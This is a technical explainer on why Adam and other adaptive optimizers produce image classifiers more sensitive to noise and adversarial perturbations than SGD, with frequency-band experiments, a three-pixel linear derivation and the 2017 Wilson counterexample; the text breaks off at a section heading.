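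Even the frequency filter removes little of an image's energy. If power falls as 1/f², the upper half of the frequency components in a 32 × 32 image holds about 7% of the energy, excluding average brightness, and the upper 90% holds about a quarter. Ma observes that an Imagenette photograph looks nearly identical to the original with 90% of its components removed. JPEG compression, by contrast, filters small blocks separately and can create visible edges between them.

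The original test images still contain the frequencies that the filter removed from training. A network with large weights on those frequencies should therefore lose accuracy on these images, but accuracy stayed high. Ma and colleagues do not name the optimizer they used here. If it was SGD, the result fits their explanation. If it was Adam or RMSprop, the weights it put on the removed frequencies seem too small to affect accuracy at the strength those frequencies have in real photographs.

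### Noise in one frequency band at a time

Ma and colleagues next tested how networks trained on unfiltered images respond to noise at different frequencies. They sorted the DCT components by distance from the zero-frequency component and divided them into ten bands, numbered 0 to 9, with the same number of components in each. The noise for band i is

Δx⁽ⁱ⁾ = Cᵀ(M⁽ⁱ⁾ ⊙ δ)C

where δ is an array of independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ², and the mask M⁽ⁱ⁾ keeps only the components in band i. For an image of d × d pixels, each band's noise has an expected energy of σ²d²/10 per color channel. Differences between bands therefore cannot come from the amount of noise.

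Ma and colleagues measured the damage from noise as clean accuracy minus the average accuracy over ten noise samples. Noise in band 0 lowered accuracy by similar amounts for networks trained with SGD, Adam and RMSprop. In higher bands, the damage to SGD networks soon fell towards zero, while the adaptively trained networks remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, the adaptively trained networks were highly vulnerable in bands 5 to 7. They attribute the variation between datasets to differences in content and resolution.

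Band 0, the lowest band, covers about a third of the frequency range along each axis because it contains a tenth of all components and low-frequency components are few. In a 32 × 32 image, it extends to about frequency 11 out of 31 and holds roughly three quarters of the energy outside average brightness. All three optimizers thus produced networks with similar sensitivity to noise in the frequencies that contain most of the picture.

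The position of the peak on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain. If sensitivity rose steadily as variance fell, the models would be most sensitive to bands 8 and 9, which have the least variance. Bands 5 to 7 may still contain enough usable detail for Adam and RMSprop to learn from, while the highest bands contain too little. Alternatively, the network's architecture may damp the finest patterns, whichever optimizer trained it.

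The effects are also modest in absolute terms. In Ma's plots, noise in a single band lowers accuracy by at most about 12 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 points on Imagenette. By comparison, SGD and Adam differ by 38 points on Imagenette under medium noise across all frequencies. A single band contains a tenth of the energy of full noise with the same σ, and noise in several bands may do more damage together than the separate losses suggest. The band results are therefore compatible with the larger gap, but they do not show that high frequencies account for all of it.

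This experiment used only random noise. An attack can combine many frequencies and adjust them to the image, so the greater vulnerability of networks trained with adaptive optimizers to attacks might depend on frequency in a different way.

### Removable frequencies can still predict the label

A network may manage without a high frequency only because lower frequencies carry the same information about the label. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, a low-frequency component equals y, and a high-frequency component equals 0.1y. A linear model can predict y perfectly from either component. The high frequency would count as irrelevant under the filtering test, because a model trained without it still makes no errors.

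The optimizers would still use the high frequency differently. Starting from zero, GD on the squared error reaches weights of about 0.99 on the low frequency and 0.10 on the high one. SignGD takes equal steps on both and, if the steps are small, reaches 0.91 on each. The signGD model is therefore about nine times as sensitive as the GD model to a disturbance in the high frequency, even though that frequency predicts the label. Greater sensitivity to high-frequency noise doesn't prove that a network's high-frequency weights are useless.

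In this example, the two solutions have the same loss because the two components always vary together. If each component also had some independent noise, a combination of both would predict the label better than either alone, so minimizing the loss would itself require some weight on the high-frequency component.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that real photographs contain such correlations. They split images into low and high frequencies at a radius r in the Fourier spectrum, a frequency representation similar to the DCT. They then trained ResNet-18 networks on only one part of the CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the complete originals:

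| Radius r | Share of components within r | Test accuracy, trained on low frequencies | Test accuracy, trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 19% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 43% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 78% | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would give 10%. Low frequencies are much more useful by themselves, which supports Ma and colleagues. But the test images also contained strong low frequencies, which the high-frequency networks had never encountered and which could have disrupted their predictions. Their near-chance results therefore do not show that high frequencies lack information.

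The low-frequency results suggest that filtering reduces accuracy more than Ma and colleagues found. The standard set-up of Wang and colleagues reached 85.6% on complete images, and removing about a fifth of the components lowered this by 8.5 points. Part of this drop may be an artifact, because Wang and colleagues rescaled the filtered training images to the usual pixel range. The training recipes also differed between the two studies. Even so, how much high-frequency content a network can lose without becoming less accurate seems to depend on the set-up.

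Testing an ordinary network on high frequencies alone gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-frequency part but incorrectly from the low-frequency part. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, an object detector scored 35.6% mean average precision on complete images, 27.5% on low frequencies and 10.7% on high frequencies. The high-frequency score is well above zero, so those frequencies help to identify and locate objects.

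### Non-robust features and low variance

A feature can be both useful for classification and easy to disrupt. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this idea a formal definition. They define a feature as a function f of the input, scaled to mean zero and variance one, and labels y as +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

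and γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but a small perturbation can cancel or reverse the correlation.

An informative low-variance direction fits this definition. For mean-zero data and an input direction u with variance λ, the feature is f(x) = u·x/√λ. An ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can shift u·x by ε, which lowers the feature's usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε/√λ. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the usefulness drops only to 0.45 if λ = 1, but to zero if λ = 0.01. The same amount of label information is much easier to destroy in a low-variance direction.

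Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks rely on non-robust features by building new training sets. For one set, they slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labeled it with that class. The labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images still achieved good accuracy on the original test set. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help classify real images.

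They also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. When they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network, the resulting network was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. Changing the information in the training data can therefore change robustness even when the training method stays the same.

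These experiments make it plausible that some high-frequency sensitivity comes from real label information, but Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features by their response to perturbations, not by frequency. Their explanation also does not cover every adversarial example, and they cite constructions by Nakkiran whose perturbations contain no features that generalize. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that useful features should also be enough for learning good general-purpose representations.

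Weight on a frequency would be a bug in this sense if the frequency contains no label information, and a non-robust feature if the frequency is faint but predictive. Ma and colleagues attribute the optimizer gap to bugs. Their noise experiment cannot distinguish bugs from non-robust features, because both make the output sensitive to noise.

### Wang and colleagues' opposite result for SGD

Wang and colleagues also compared optimizers, and their result appears to contradict that of Ma and colleagues. Of SGD, Adam, Adagrad, AdaDelta (another adaptive method) and RMSprop, only SGD showed a strong tendency to pick up high-frequency content. They mention this in a single sentence and give no figures.

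The learning rate may be responsible. Wang and colleagues changed one element at a time from a standard set-up that used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. If they kept that rate for SGD, it was at least 500 times lower than the rates Ma and colleagues selected for SGD, and training may have been far from complete after 100 epochs.

The two studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on images with the high frequencies removed, while Ma and colleagues added noise to those frequencies. In a linear model with weight 10 on a component whose standard deviation is 0.01, removing the component typically changes the output by 0.1, while adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 typically changes it by 0.8. A network can therefore depend little on the natural content of a frequency and still be very sensitive to noise there. Both results would hold if SGD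 networks made more use of real high-frequency content while Adam networks had larger weights on components with hardly any content.

Wang and colleagues also smoothed a trained network's first-layer filters to reduce its sensitivity to high frequencies. This raised accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under the same attack. High-frequency sensitivity in the first layer seems to explain only a small part of the vulnerability to attacks. However, the test is crude because they did not retrain the later layers after smoothing the filters.

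### The comparison that would separate the explanations

Training networks on low-pass filtered images with both SGD and Adam, then comparing their robustness, would help decide between two explanations for Adam's fragility. After filtering, the removed frequencies have zero variance in the training data, so neither optimizer can learn anything from them. If Adam puts weight on these frequencies regardless of their content, its networks should still be more fragile than SGD's when noise is added there. If Adam's fragility comes from learning faint label information in these frequencies, the gap should shrink. Ma and colleagues report only clean test accuracy for their filtered-image networks and do not compare optimizers on them.

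Applying the same filter to the test inputs, after adding the noise or attack, would stop high-frequency disturbances from reaching the network. Any remaining gap between SGD and Adam would then have to come from the lower frequencies.

The relabeling method of Ilyas and colleagues could provide another test. One could attack a network trained with Adam using only high-frequency changes, label each altered image with the attack's target class, and train a new network on these images. Good accuracy on ordinary test images would show that the original network had learned real high-frequency information. Chance-level accuracy would favor the explanation of Ma and colleagues, although the new network might also have failed to learn a weak signal.

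### Spectral bias concerns a different kind of frequency

Research on neural networks also uses "frequency" for a property of the function that a network computes. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes input frequency from response frequency. Input frequency is how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel in an image, and response frequency is how quickly the network's output changes as the input changes. Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying ones, usually refers to response frequency.

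Response frequency describes how rapidly a model's output oscillates as its input changes, and it can be high or low regardless of which image frequencies the model uses. A linear model whose weights form a fine checkerboard responds only to high image frequencies, but its output changes at a constant rate and never oscillates. A model that computes the sine of 100 times the average brightness uses only the lowest image frequency, but its output oscillates rapidly as brightness changes. Evidence that an optimizer produces functions with high response frequency is therefore not evidence that its networks rely on fine image detail.

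Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness For Two-Layer Neural Networks*, examined response frequency and robustness with two training methods. Their networks compute a sum of cosines:

β(x) = Σₖ aₖ cos(ωₖ·x + bₖ)

For an image x, each ωₖ is a pattern the same size as the image. The length of ωₖ determines the response frequency, which is how quickly the cosine oscillates as x moves in the direction of ωₖ. The fineness of the pattern determines which image frequencies affect the cosine.

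The study compared SGD with adaptive random Fourier features (ARFF). ARFF draws the frequencies ωₖ at random, uses a sampling procedure to favor those that are strong in the target function, and computes the amplitudes aₖ by regularized least squares. It is not an adaptive method like Adam. The study therefore tests whether spectral bias is linked to robustness, but it does not test Adam or RMSprop.

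Kammonen and colleagues measured spectral bias as

SB = (E_high − E_low) / (E_high + E_low)

where E_high and E_low are the network's errors above and below a cutoff frequency. They chose the cutoff so that each side held half of the target function's variance. A value of zero means equal errors on both sides, and a value near one means that nearly all the error is at high frequencies. On a one-dimensional function with a sharp jump near zero, SB stayed close to one for SGD and came close to zero for ARFF.

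They then trained both kinds of network to the same accuracy on MNIST and added Gaussian noise to the test images. The results depended on how they applied the noise:

| Test | More robust method |
|---|---|
| Noise on 50 randomly chosen pixels | ARFF |
| Noise on all 784 pixels | SGD |
| Noise on all 784 pixels, with training stopped at the best accuracy on noisy validation images | ARFF |

The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10. Lower spectral bias therefore did not consistently go with either more or less robustness. Spectral bias was also not measured on the image classifiers themselves, so the difference found on the one-dimensional function may not apply to them.

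The frequency content of the noise cannot explain why the ranking reversed between the first two tests. Independent noise on randomly chosen pixels has, on average, equal energy in every DCT component, whether it affects 50 pixels or all 784. At the same σ, noise on all 784 pixels has about 16 times as much energy and is spread over the whole image. A linear model's typical change in output would depend only on σ, the share of affected pixels and ‖w‖₂, so the model with the larger ‖w‖₂ would be more sensitive in both tests. The reversal must therefore depend on the networks' nonlinear response to the size or concentration of the noise.

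## Why would an adaptive update put weight where the data do not vary?

In a linear model, the gradient has no component along a direction in which the data do not vary, so gradient descent never changes the weight there. SignGD usually does, because it replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, and the resulting vector has a component along that direction. Ma and colleagues derive both results for linear regression.

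In their model, the output is w·x and the label is w*·x, without noise. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and their DCT components are uncorrelated, with variance σᵢ² for frequency i. A tilde marks DCT coefficients, so w̃ᵢ is the model's weight on frequency i and w̃ᵢ* is the target. The clean loss is

½ Σᵢ σᵢ² (w̃ᵢ − w̃ᵢ*)²

If σᵢ² is zero, w̃ᵢ drops out of the loss and can take any value. Such a weight is unused, meaning it has no effect on the output for any image from the data distribution.

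### What unused weight costs under attack

For an input x, let r = (w − w*)·x be the model's error. The worst ℓ2 perturbation enlarges this error by ε‖w‖₂, so the loss becomes ½(|r| + ε‖w‖₂)². To average this over inputs, let s² = Σᵢ σᵢ²(w̃ᵢ − w̃ᵢ*)² be the variance of r. The mean of |r| for a Gaussian is s√(2/π), which gives the adversarial risk

½s² + ε √(2/π) s ‖w‖₂ + (ε²/2) ‖w‖₂²

The published formula has s² instead of s in the middle term, because a square root is missing, and Ma repeated the slip in 2025. It does not affect the comparison of optimizers, which concerns solutions with zero clean loss. There s is zero, and only the last term remains:

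adversarial risk = (ε²/2) ‖w‖₂²

All zero-loss solutions share the same weights on the frequencies that vary, so they differ only in their weights on the frequencies that do not, the unused weights. An unused weight of size a adds ε²a²/2 to the risk and nothing to the clean loss, so the most robust of these solutions sets every unused weight to zero. This ranking holds for ℓ2 attacks; an ℓ∞ limit would change the norm in the formula.

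### GD never changes an unused weight

The gradient on a batch is an average of the inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it, so it lies in the span of the data, the set of all weighted sums of inputs. An unused direction is at right angles to every input, and therefore to the gradient. This is true for a single example, a batch or the full dataset, and for momentum, which only adds up past gradients.

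For every principal component i, each step of GD on the full loss multiplies the error in w̃ᵢ by 1 − ησᵢ². Weights on low-variance components therefore change slowly, and weights on components with no variance keep their starting values, even if those are nonzero. As a result, GD ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point.

### Why signs leave the span of the data

Consider three pixels in a row whose middle value is always the average of the outer two. The three DCT directions then have a simple meaning:

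| Component | Direction | Varies in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | yes |
| Slope | (1, 0, −1)/√2 | yes |
| Bend | (1, −2, 1)/√6 | no |

Suppose the gradient is (3, 1, −1). Its bend component is (3 − 2 − 1)/√6 = 0, because the bend has no influence on the loss. The signs of the gradient are (1, 1, −1), and their bend component is (1 − 2 − 1)/√6 ≈ −0.82. A signGD step subtracts η times the sign vector, so it raises the bend weight by about 0.82η.

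An adaptive update puts weight where the data do not vary because taking the signs of the gradient and then rotating into the DCT basis gives a different result from rotating first and then taking signs. In the DCT basis, the gradient's bend component is zero, and the sign of zero is zero. In the pixel basis, that zero corresponds to a relation between three non-zero numbers, and taking signs destroys that relation.

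For some gradients, the step stays in the span of the data. If only the brightness weight is wrong, all three pixels have the same gradient and therefore the same sign, so the step stays in the span. If only the slope weight is wrong, the signs are (1, 0, −1) or the reverse, which is again a pure slope. The bend weight moves only when the gradient mixes brightness and slope. Two pixels that are always equal never cause the problem, since they receive the same gradient and hence the same sign.

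### The three-pixel example, step by step

Ma and colleagues tested the analysis on this three-pixel model with the following values:

| | Brightness | Slope | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Target weight | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Starting weight | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The learning rate is 0.01. The brightness component contributes A = σ₀²(w̃₀ − w̃₀*)/√3 to the gradient of each pixel weight. The slope component contributes B = σ₁²(w̃₁ − w̃₁*)/√2 to the first pixel's gradient and −B to the third's, so the three gradients are A + B, A and A − B. At the start, A is −0.0288 and B is −0.0177, which makes the gradients about −0.0465, −0.0288 and −0.0111.

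All three gradients are negative, so signGD raises every pixel weight by 0.01. This raises the brightness weight by 0.0173 and leaves the other two unchanged. Each step also shrinks |A| by 0.0001 but does not change B. After about 111 steps, |A| falls below |B| and the gradient of the last pixel, A − B, turns positive.

From then on, signGD raises the first two pixel weights and lowers the last one. Each step adds 0.0058 to the brightness weight and 0.0141 to the slope weight, and subtracts 0.0082 from the bend weight. The brightness weight takes about 531 steps to reach its target, and by then the bend weight has fallen to roughly −4.3.

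At that point A changes sign at every step, so the middle pixel's weight moves up and down by 0.01. The slope weight still needs about 177 steps to reach 10. The bend weight only fluctuates by 0.008 around −4.3, because no part of the gradient moves it back.

| Steps so far | Brightness weight | Slope weight | Bend weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| about 111 | 1.9 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
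| about 642 | 5.0 | 7.5 | −4.3 |
| about 820 | 5.0 | 10.0 | −4.3 |

GD ends at 5, 10 and 0.02, but it takes far longer. Each step multiplies the error in the slope weight by 1 − 0.000025, so GD needs about 184,000 steps to reduce it from 10 to 0.1.

GD ends with pixel weights of about (9.97, 2.87, −4.18) and signGD with about (8.2, 6.4, −5.9). The two models give the same output, up to the jitter, whenever the middle pixel is the average of its neighbors. SignGD's middle weight is too large because it grew as fast as the first weight for more than 600 steps, although its gradient was smaller throughout.

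With ε = √2, the adversarial risk equals the squared length of the weight vector. The risk is about 125 for GD (25 + 100 + 0.0004) and 143.5 for signGD (25 + 100 + 18.5), a ratio of about 1.15. Ma and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.146 in a simulation that estimated each gradient from 1,000 fresh inputs. The plot in Ma's thesis shows risks of 123 and 141, both about 2% below the calculated values, so the ratio hardly changes.

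The simulation also included Adam and RMSprop. Adam's brightness and slope errors closely followed those of signGD, and its bend weight grew in the same way until the brightness weight reached its target. Both Adam and RMSprop ended with higher adversarial risk than GD. In this model, signGD is a reasonable substitute for Adam.

### How large the effect can get

Ma and colleagues also give a general formula for three pixels. They assume that the starting weights are small compared with the targets and that the variance ratio q = σ₁²/σ₀² is below 1/3. The size of the change in the bend weight is then

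- √2 |w̃₀*| if |A| < |B| at the start
- √3 q |w̃₁*| if |A| > |B| at the start

Their version has a constant in front that may be up to two times smaller. The smaller value applies only if |A| and |B| are exactly equal at every step, which practically never happens with random starting weights. Dividing the two adversarial risks gives

- 1 + 2 w̃₀*² / (w̃₀*² + w̃₁*²) if |A| < |B| at the start
- 1 + 3q² w̃₁*² / (w̃₀*² + w̃₁*²) if |A| > |B| at the start

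The worked example has |A| > |B| and q = 1/4, so the ratio is 1 + (3/16)(100/125) = 1.15. The paper's main text misprints w̃₁* as w̃₀* in the numerator for this case. The misprinted formula would predict a range of 1.01 to 1.04, which excludes the measured 1.146. The appendix derivation has w̃₁*, which gives the stated range of 1.04 to 1.15, and Ma's thesis corrects the formula.

Under these assumptions, the ratio cannot exceed 9/7, or about 1.29, which is the upper limit for both formulas. The first formula alone would allow a ratio of up to 3, but it applies only if |A| < |B|, which requires the brightness target to be small compared with the slope target.

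A risk ratio of 1.15 means that the worst-case change in output is only 7% larger for signGD than for GD, because the risk grows with the square of the weight vector's length. The difference is much greater for a disturbance purely along the bend, which changes the signGD output by 4.3 times its size and the GD output by 0.02 times its size. This has only a small effect on the overall risk because most of that risk comes from the weights that both models need, 5 and 10. The linear model therefore explains a gap under noise in selected frequencies better than a large gap under ordinary attacks.

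Three pixels are few, and Ma and colleagues have no formula for larger inputs, because the signs then depend on many errors at once. One case with many pixels is simple, however. Suppose only the slowest cosine wave (k = 1) varies, the label depends on it, and all weights start at zero. The gradient is always a multiple of this wave, so its signs form a square wave that is positive on one half of the row and negative on the other. A square wave contains the odd-numbered waves k = 3, 5, 7 and so on, with strengths 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on relative to k = 1. When signGD has learned the correct weight w̃₁* on the slow wave, it has also put weights of size w̃₁*/3, w̃₁*/5 and so on where the data do not vary. The squared length of the weight vector is then

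w̃₁*² (1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + …) = (π²/8) w̃₁*² ≈ 1.23 w̃₁*²

GD learns only w̃₁*, so the risk ratio is 1.23. The effect therefore also occurs in many dimensions, and a single useful frequency is enough to produce it. But it is no larger than in the three-pixel case. Nearly half of the extra squared weight falls on k = 3, a coarse pattern, so signGD does not favor the finest detail, at least in this case.

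### The effect depends on the coordinate system

The effect disappears if the unused direction is a coordinate axis. If the three-pixel model received the DCT components as inputs instead of the pixels, the gradient of the bend weight would be exactly zero at every step, so signGD, Adam and RMSprop would all leave it at 0.02. SignGD would learn the brightness weight in about 499 steps and the slope weight in about 1,001, and its adversarial risk would match GD's. The data, model and loss are unchanged, so the whole 15% difference comes from the coordinates used to represent the inputs.

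The corner pixels in MNIST's images of handwritten digits are always black, so they have no variance. If black is stored as zero, a linear model's weights on these pixels never receive a gradient. If preprocessing shifts black to another value, the weights do receive a gradient and act as part of the model's constant term. The claim that no variance means no gradient therefore requires centered inputs.

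The mechanism does not depend on high frequency either. Shuffling the three pixels the same way in every image turns the bend into a different pattern, which may not be a pure frequency. One pixel is still the average of the other two, and signGD takes the same steps on the shuffled weights, so the adversarial risk does not change. Ma and colleagues note that an irrelevant frequency always makes some pixels redundant, but that pixels can be redundant even when no frequency is irrelevant. In photographs, the redundancy is mainly at high frequencies.

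*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains which optimizers have this dependence. Adam squares each gradient entry separately, so rotating the coordinates changes how it trains, though reordering them or flipping their signs does not. Rotation does not affect GD, with or without momentum, or scalar-Adam, a variant that divides all steps by one shared number computed from the mean squared gradient. In the linear model, scalar-Adam would stay in the span of the data, as GD does. Muon would too, since its update for a single row of weights is the gradient scaled to a fixed length. Adaptive step sizes therefore cause the problem only when they differ between coordinates.

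Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, prove a more general result for linear models with more weights than examples. If an update applies a fixed function to the gradient, and the function's output always stays in the span of the data, training reaches the same solution as GD. Gradient clipping, which shortens gradients that are too long, and normalized GD, which uses only the gradient's direction, both meet this condition.

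For functions that leave the span, Ghane and colleagues show that the end point can depend on the step size, and they observed this numerically for a simplified Adam-like update. They also prove that the end point's distance from GD's solution is at most a constant times the starting point's distance from it. Fine-tuning a model that is already close to a GD solution should therefore not move it far away. The proof requires a smooth function, so it does not cover signGD, but the three-pixel formula has the same form because the change in the bend weight is proportional to a target weight.

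A smaller learning rate does not shrink the bend weight in the three-pixel example. Halving η halves every step but doubles the number of steps, so the weight still ends near −4.3. Singh found a similar persistence in a different model, when fitting products of two smaller matrices to four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel. As the learning rate fell, Adam's solution moved closer to GD's but then stopped. The remaining distance was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between the solutions of two GD runs with different learning rates.

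Singh also tested the cause more directly, by recovering a simple matrix from a limited number of measurements. Gradually changing Adam from separate scaling for each coordinate to one shared scaling lowered the recovery error from 0.570 to 0.201. This supports the idea that Adam and GD reach different solutions because Adam scales each coordinate separately. It does not show that Adam's solutions are less robust, because Singh measured recovery and not the response to perturbed inputs. SignGD with momentum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when Singh lowered the learning rate over a long enough period, so sign-based updates can also avoid the problem under some conditions.

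### Rotating the coordinates of real networks

If the coordinate system also matters in deep networks, rotating it should change what Adam does. Two sets of experiments rotated a network's weights without changing the functions it can represent. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) did this for a GPT-2 language model with 125 million weights. A full rotation matrix for that many weights would be too large to store, so the experiment combined random reorderings with many small rotations. Adam trained the rotated model significantly worse than the original.

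*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotating all weights together harmed Adam more than rotating each layer separately. However, rotation cost hardly any performance in a ResNet, the same general type of image classifier as most of the networks Ma and colleagues studied. The coordinate system therefore seems to matter least in the kind of network for which the robustness gap is best documented.

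This is a reason for caution but does not refute the explanation. The rotation experiments measured how well training went. In the three-pixel example, signGD reaches nearly zero clean loss in both coordinate systems, and only the adversarial risk differs. A ResNet could likewise keep its accuracy under rotation while its robustness changes, and an experiment that records only accuracy would not detect the change.

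Rotating the weights of a linear model is equivalent to rotating its inputs. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) uses this equivalence to study methods that choose a better coordinate system before training, and shows that they can make Adam less sensitive to the original one. In a deep network, rotating the inputs affects the first layer directly and later layers only through the first layer's output. In a convolutional network, each first-layer weight vector covers a small patch of the image, often 3 × 3 pixels. Its unused directions are patterns within a patch, which do not correspond one-to-one to the frequencies of the whole image.

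### When the variance is small but not zero

The high frequencies in photographs vary a little, and when every direction has some variance, the clean loss has a single minimum. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier proof that signGD then converges to this minimum if the learning rate shrinks towards zero. If the label does not depend on the low-variance direction, the weight there is zero at the minimum, so signGD eventually removes the weight it put there.

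Suppose the bend in the three-pixel example had a variance of 0.0001, one hundredth of the brightness variance, and the label still did not depend on it. SignGD with exact gradients would again push the bend weight to about −4.2, because the large errors in brightness and slope would determine the signs of the gradients. Once those errors were gone, the small gradient along the bend would determine the signs. The steps would be as long as before, so signGD would bring the weight most of the way back to zero within a few hundred steps. Under GD, the bend weight would by then still be close to its starting value of 0.02, since halving it would take about 693,000 steps.

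In this model, the extra weight is therefore temporary when the variance is small but non-zero. If it persists in image classifiers, something must be preventing the correction. Training might end too early, the learning rate might be too large for the small gradient to determine the signs, or noise from small batches might hide that gradient. Alternatively, the low-variance directions might carry information about the label, in which case the correct weight is not zero and the mechanism is different.

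### Starting weights and GD's own fragility

GD is robust in the three-pixel example because the bend weight starts at 0.02. Ma and colleagues point out that GD has no means of removing unused weight, so its robustness depends on the initialization. If there are m unused directions and each weight starts as a random number with variance τ², then the expected adversarial risk of GD's solution is

(ε²/2) (sum of squared target weights + mτ²)

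The risk therefore grows with the number of unused directions. If half of the 3,072 values in a small color image are unused, a starting standard deviation of 0.02 adds only 0.6 to the sum in brackets, but a standard deviation of 1 adds 1,536. Common initialization schemes prevent such a large addition by making the starting variance τ² inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps mτ² to at most about 1 or 2 for any image size.

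If all weights started at zero, GD would reach the most robust of the solutions with zero clean loss, but signGD would still push the bend weight to about −4.3.

Ma and colleagues conclude that GD is always more robust than signGD in this model, but this holds only if the starting weights are small, as they assume. SignGD shifts the bend weight by about −4.3 wherever it starts. If the weight started at +4.3, signGD would bring it near zero while GD would leave it at 4.3, making signGD more robust. The same is true for any starting value above about 2.2, half the size of the shift. Random starting weights that large would be unusual, but the weights of a pretrained network need not be small, so the result may not extend to fine-tuning.

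### From signGD to Adam with small batches

SignGD matches Adam best when the gradient is nearly free of noise. When the noise in a batch gradient is much larger than the mean gradient, the sign of the batch gradient is almost random, and its average is roughly proportional to the mean gradient divided by the size of the noise. If the noise is equally large in every pixel, the average step points along the mean gradient and stays in the span of the data. Adam behaves similarly, since noise enlarges the denominator of its update. Small batches should therefore reduce the average movement into unused directions, although each step still leaves the span and adds some random weight there.

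*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that batch size can change Adam's solution in a related problem, classifying data that a linear model can separate perfectly. Adam on the full dataset approaches the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ margin, the solution typical of sign-based methods. Adam with a batch size of one approaches the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin on a certain class of structured datasets, which is also GD's solution. SignGD with enough momentum remains biased toward the ℓ∞ margin at every batch size.

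The agreement between signGD and Adam in Ma and colleagues' simulation therefore supports substituting signGD for Adam only when gradient noise is low. Image classifiers train on batches whose gradients can be much noisier, so Adam may behave more like GD there than the linear analysis suggests. Ma and colleagues list their use of signGD and their focus on linear models as limitations.

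## What does the 2017 counterexample against adaptive methods say about robustness?

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a classification problem in which Adam, RMSprop and Adagrad fit the training data perfectly but label every new example as positive, while SGD classifies all new examples correctly. They studied accuracy on unmodified data. Khoury later showed that the adaptive solution is also far more sensitive to perturbations than SGD's. Both failures involve weight on features that occur in only one training example. However, a small change to the problem removes the errors on unmodified data without removing the sensitivity to perturbations.

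### The construction

Each of the n training examples has a label y of +1 or −1, with +1 slightly more common. The features are:

| Feature | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Label feature | 1 | −1 |
| Two constant features | 1 each | 1 each |
| The example's own private features | one feature, equal to 1 | five features, each equal to 1 |
| Private features of all other examples | 0 | 0 |

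A linear model learns to output the label by minimizing squared error. The label feature alone is enough to do this. The constant features act as an intercept, and the private features are useless for new examples, which have their own private features. But the model has more weights than training examples, so infinitely many solutions fit the training data exactly.

Private features are low-variance directions. In a training set of 200 examples, a private feature equals 1 once and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 0.005, compared with about 1 for the label feature. Suppose there are 100 examples of each class, so there are 600 private features. Let u be the unit vector that combines them with equal weights, positive for the features of positive examples and negative for those of negative examples. Then u·x is 0.04 for every positive training example and −0.20 for every negative one.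 The variance along u is only 0.015, yet u separates the training classes perfectly, while u·x is zero for every new example.

### Why adaptive methods give every feature equal weight

With all weights at zero, the gradient of each weight is, up to sign, the sum over the examples of the feature's value times the label. Its size is n for the label feature, n₊ − n₋ for each constant feature and 1 for each private feature, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. An adaptive method divides each gradient by its size, so all weights move by the same amount. The weights become negative for the private features of negative examples and positive for all other features.

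If τ is the common size of the weights, the outputs on the training examples are

- τ(1 + 2 + 1) = 4τ for a positive example
- τ(−1 + 2 − 5) = −4τ for a negative example

With one and five private features, these outputs are equal and opposite, so the model has covered the same fraction of the distance to every label. Every later gradient is therefore a multiple of the first, and all weights keep changing by equal amounts until τ reaches 1/4 and the training error is zero. Wilson and colleagues prove this for Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam, leaving out the small constant δ in the denominator. The proof requires more positive than negative examples, since otherwise the constant features would not receive positive weights.

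For a new example, only the label feature and the two constants contribute to the output. The output is (y + 2)/4, which is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one. Both outputs are positive, so the model misclassifies every negative example, and its error rate approaches one half as the classes become balanced.

The test examples contain features that never occurred in training, which may seem unfair. But Wilson and colleagues also give a version in which training and test examples come from the same large pool, and the error rates approach the same values as the pool grows.

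### What SGD learns instead

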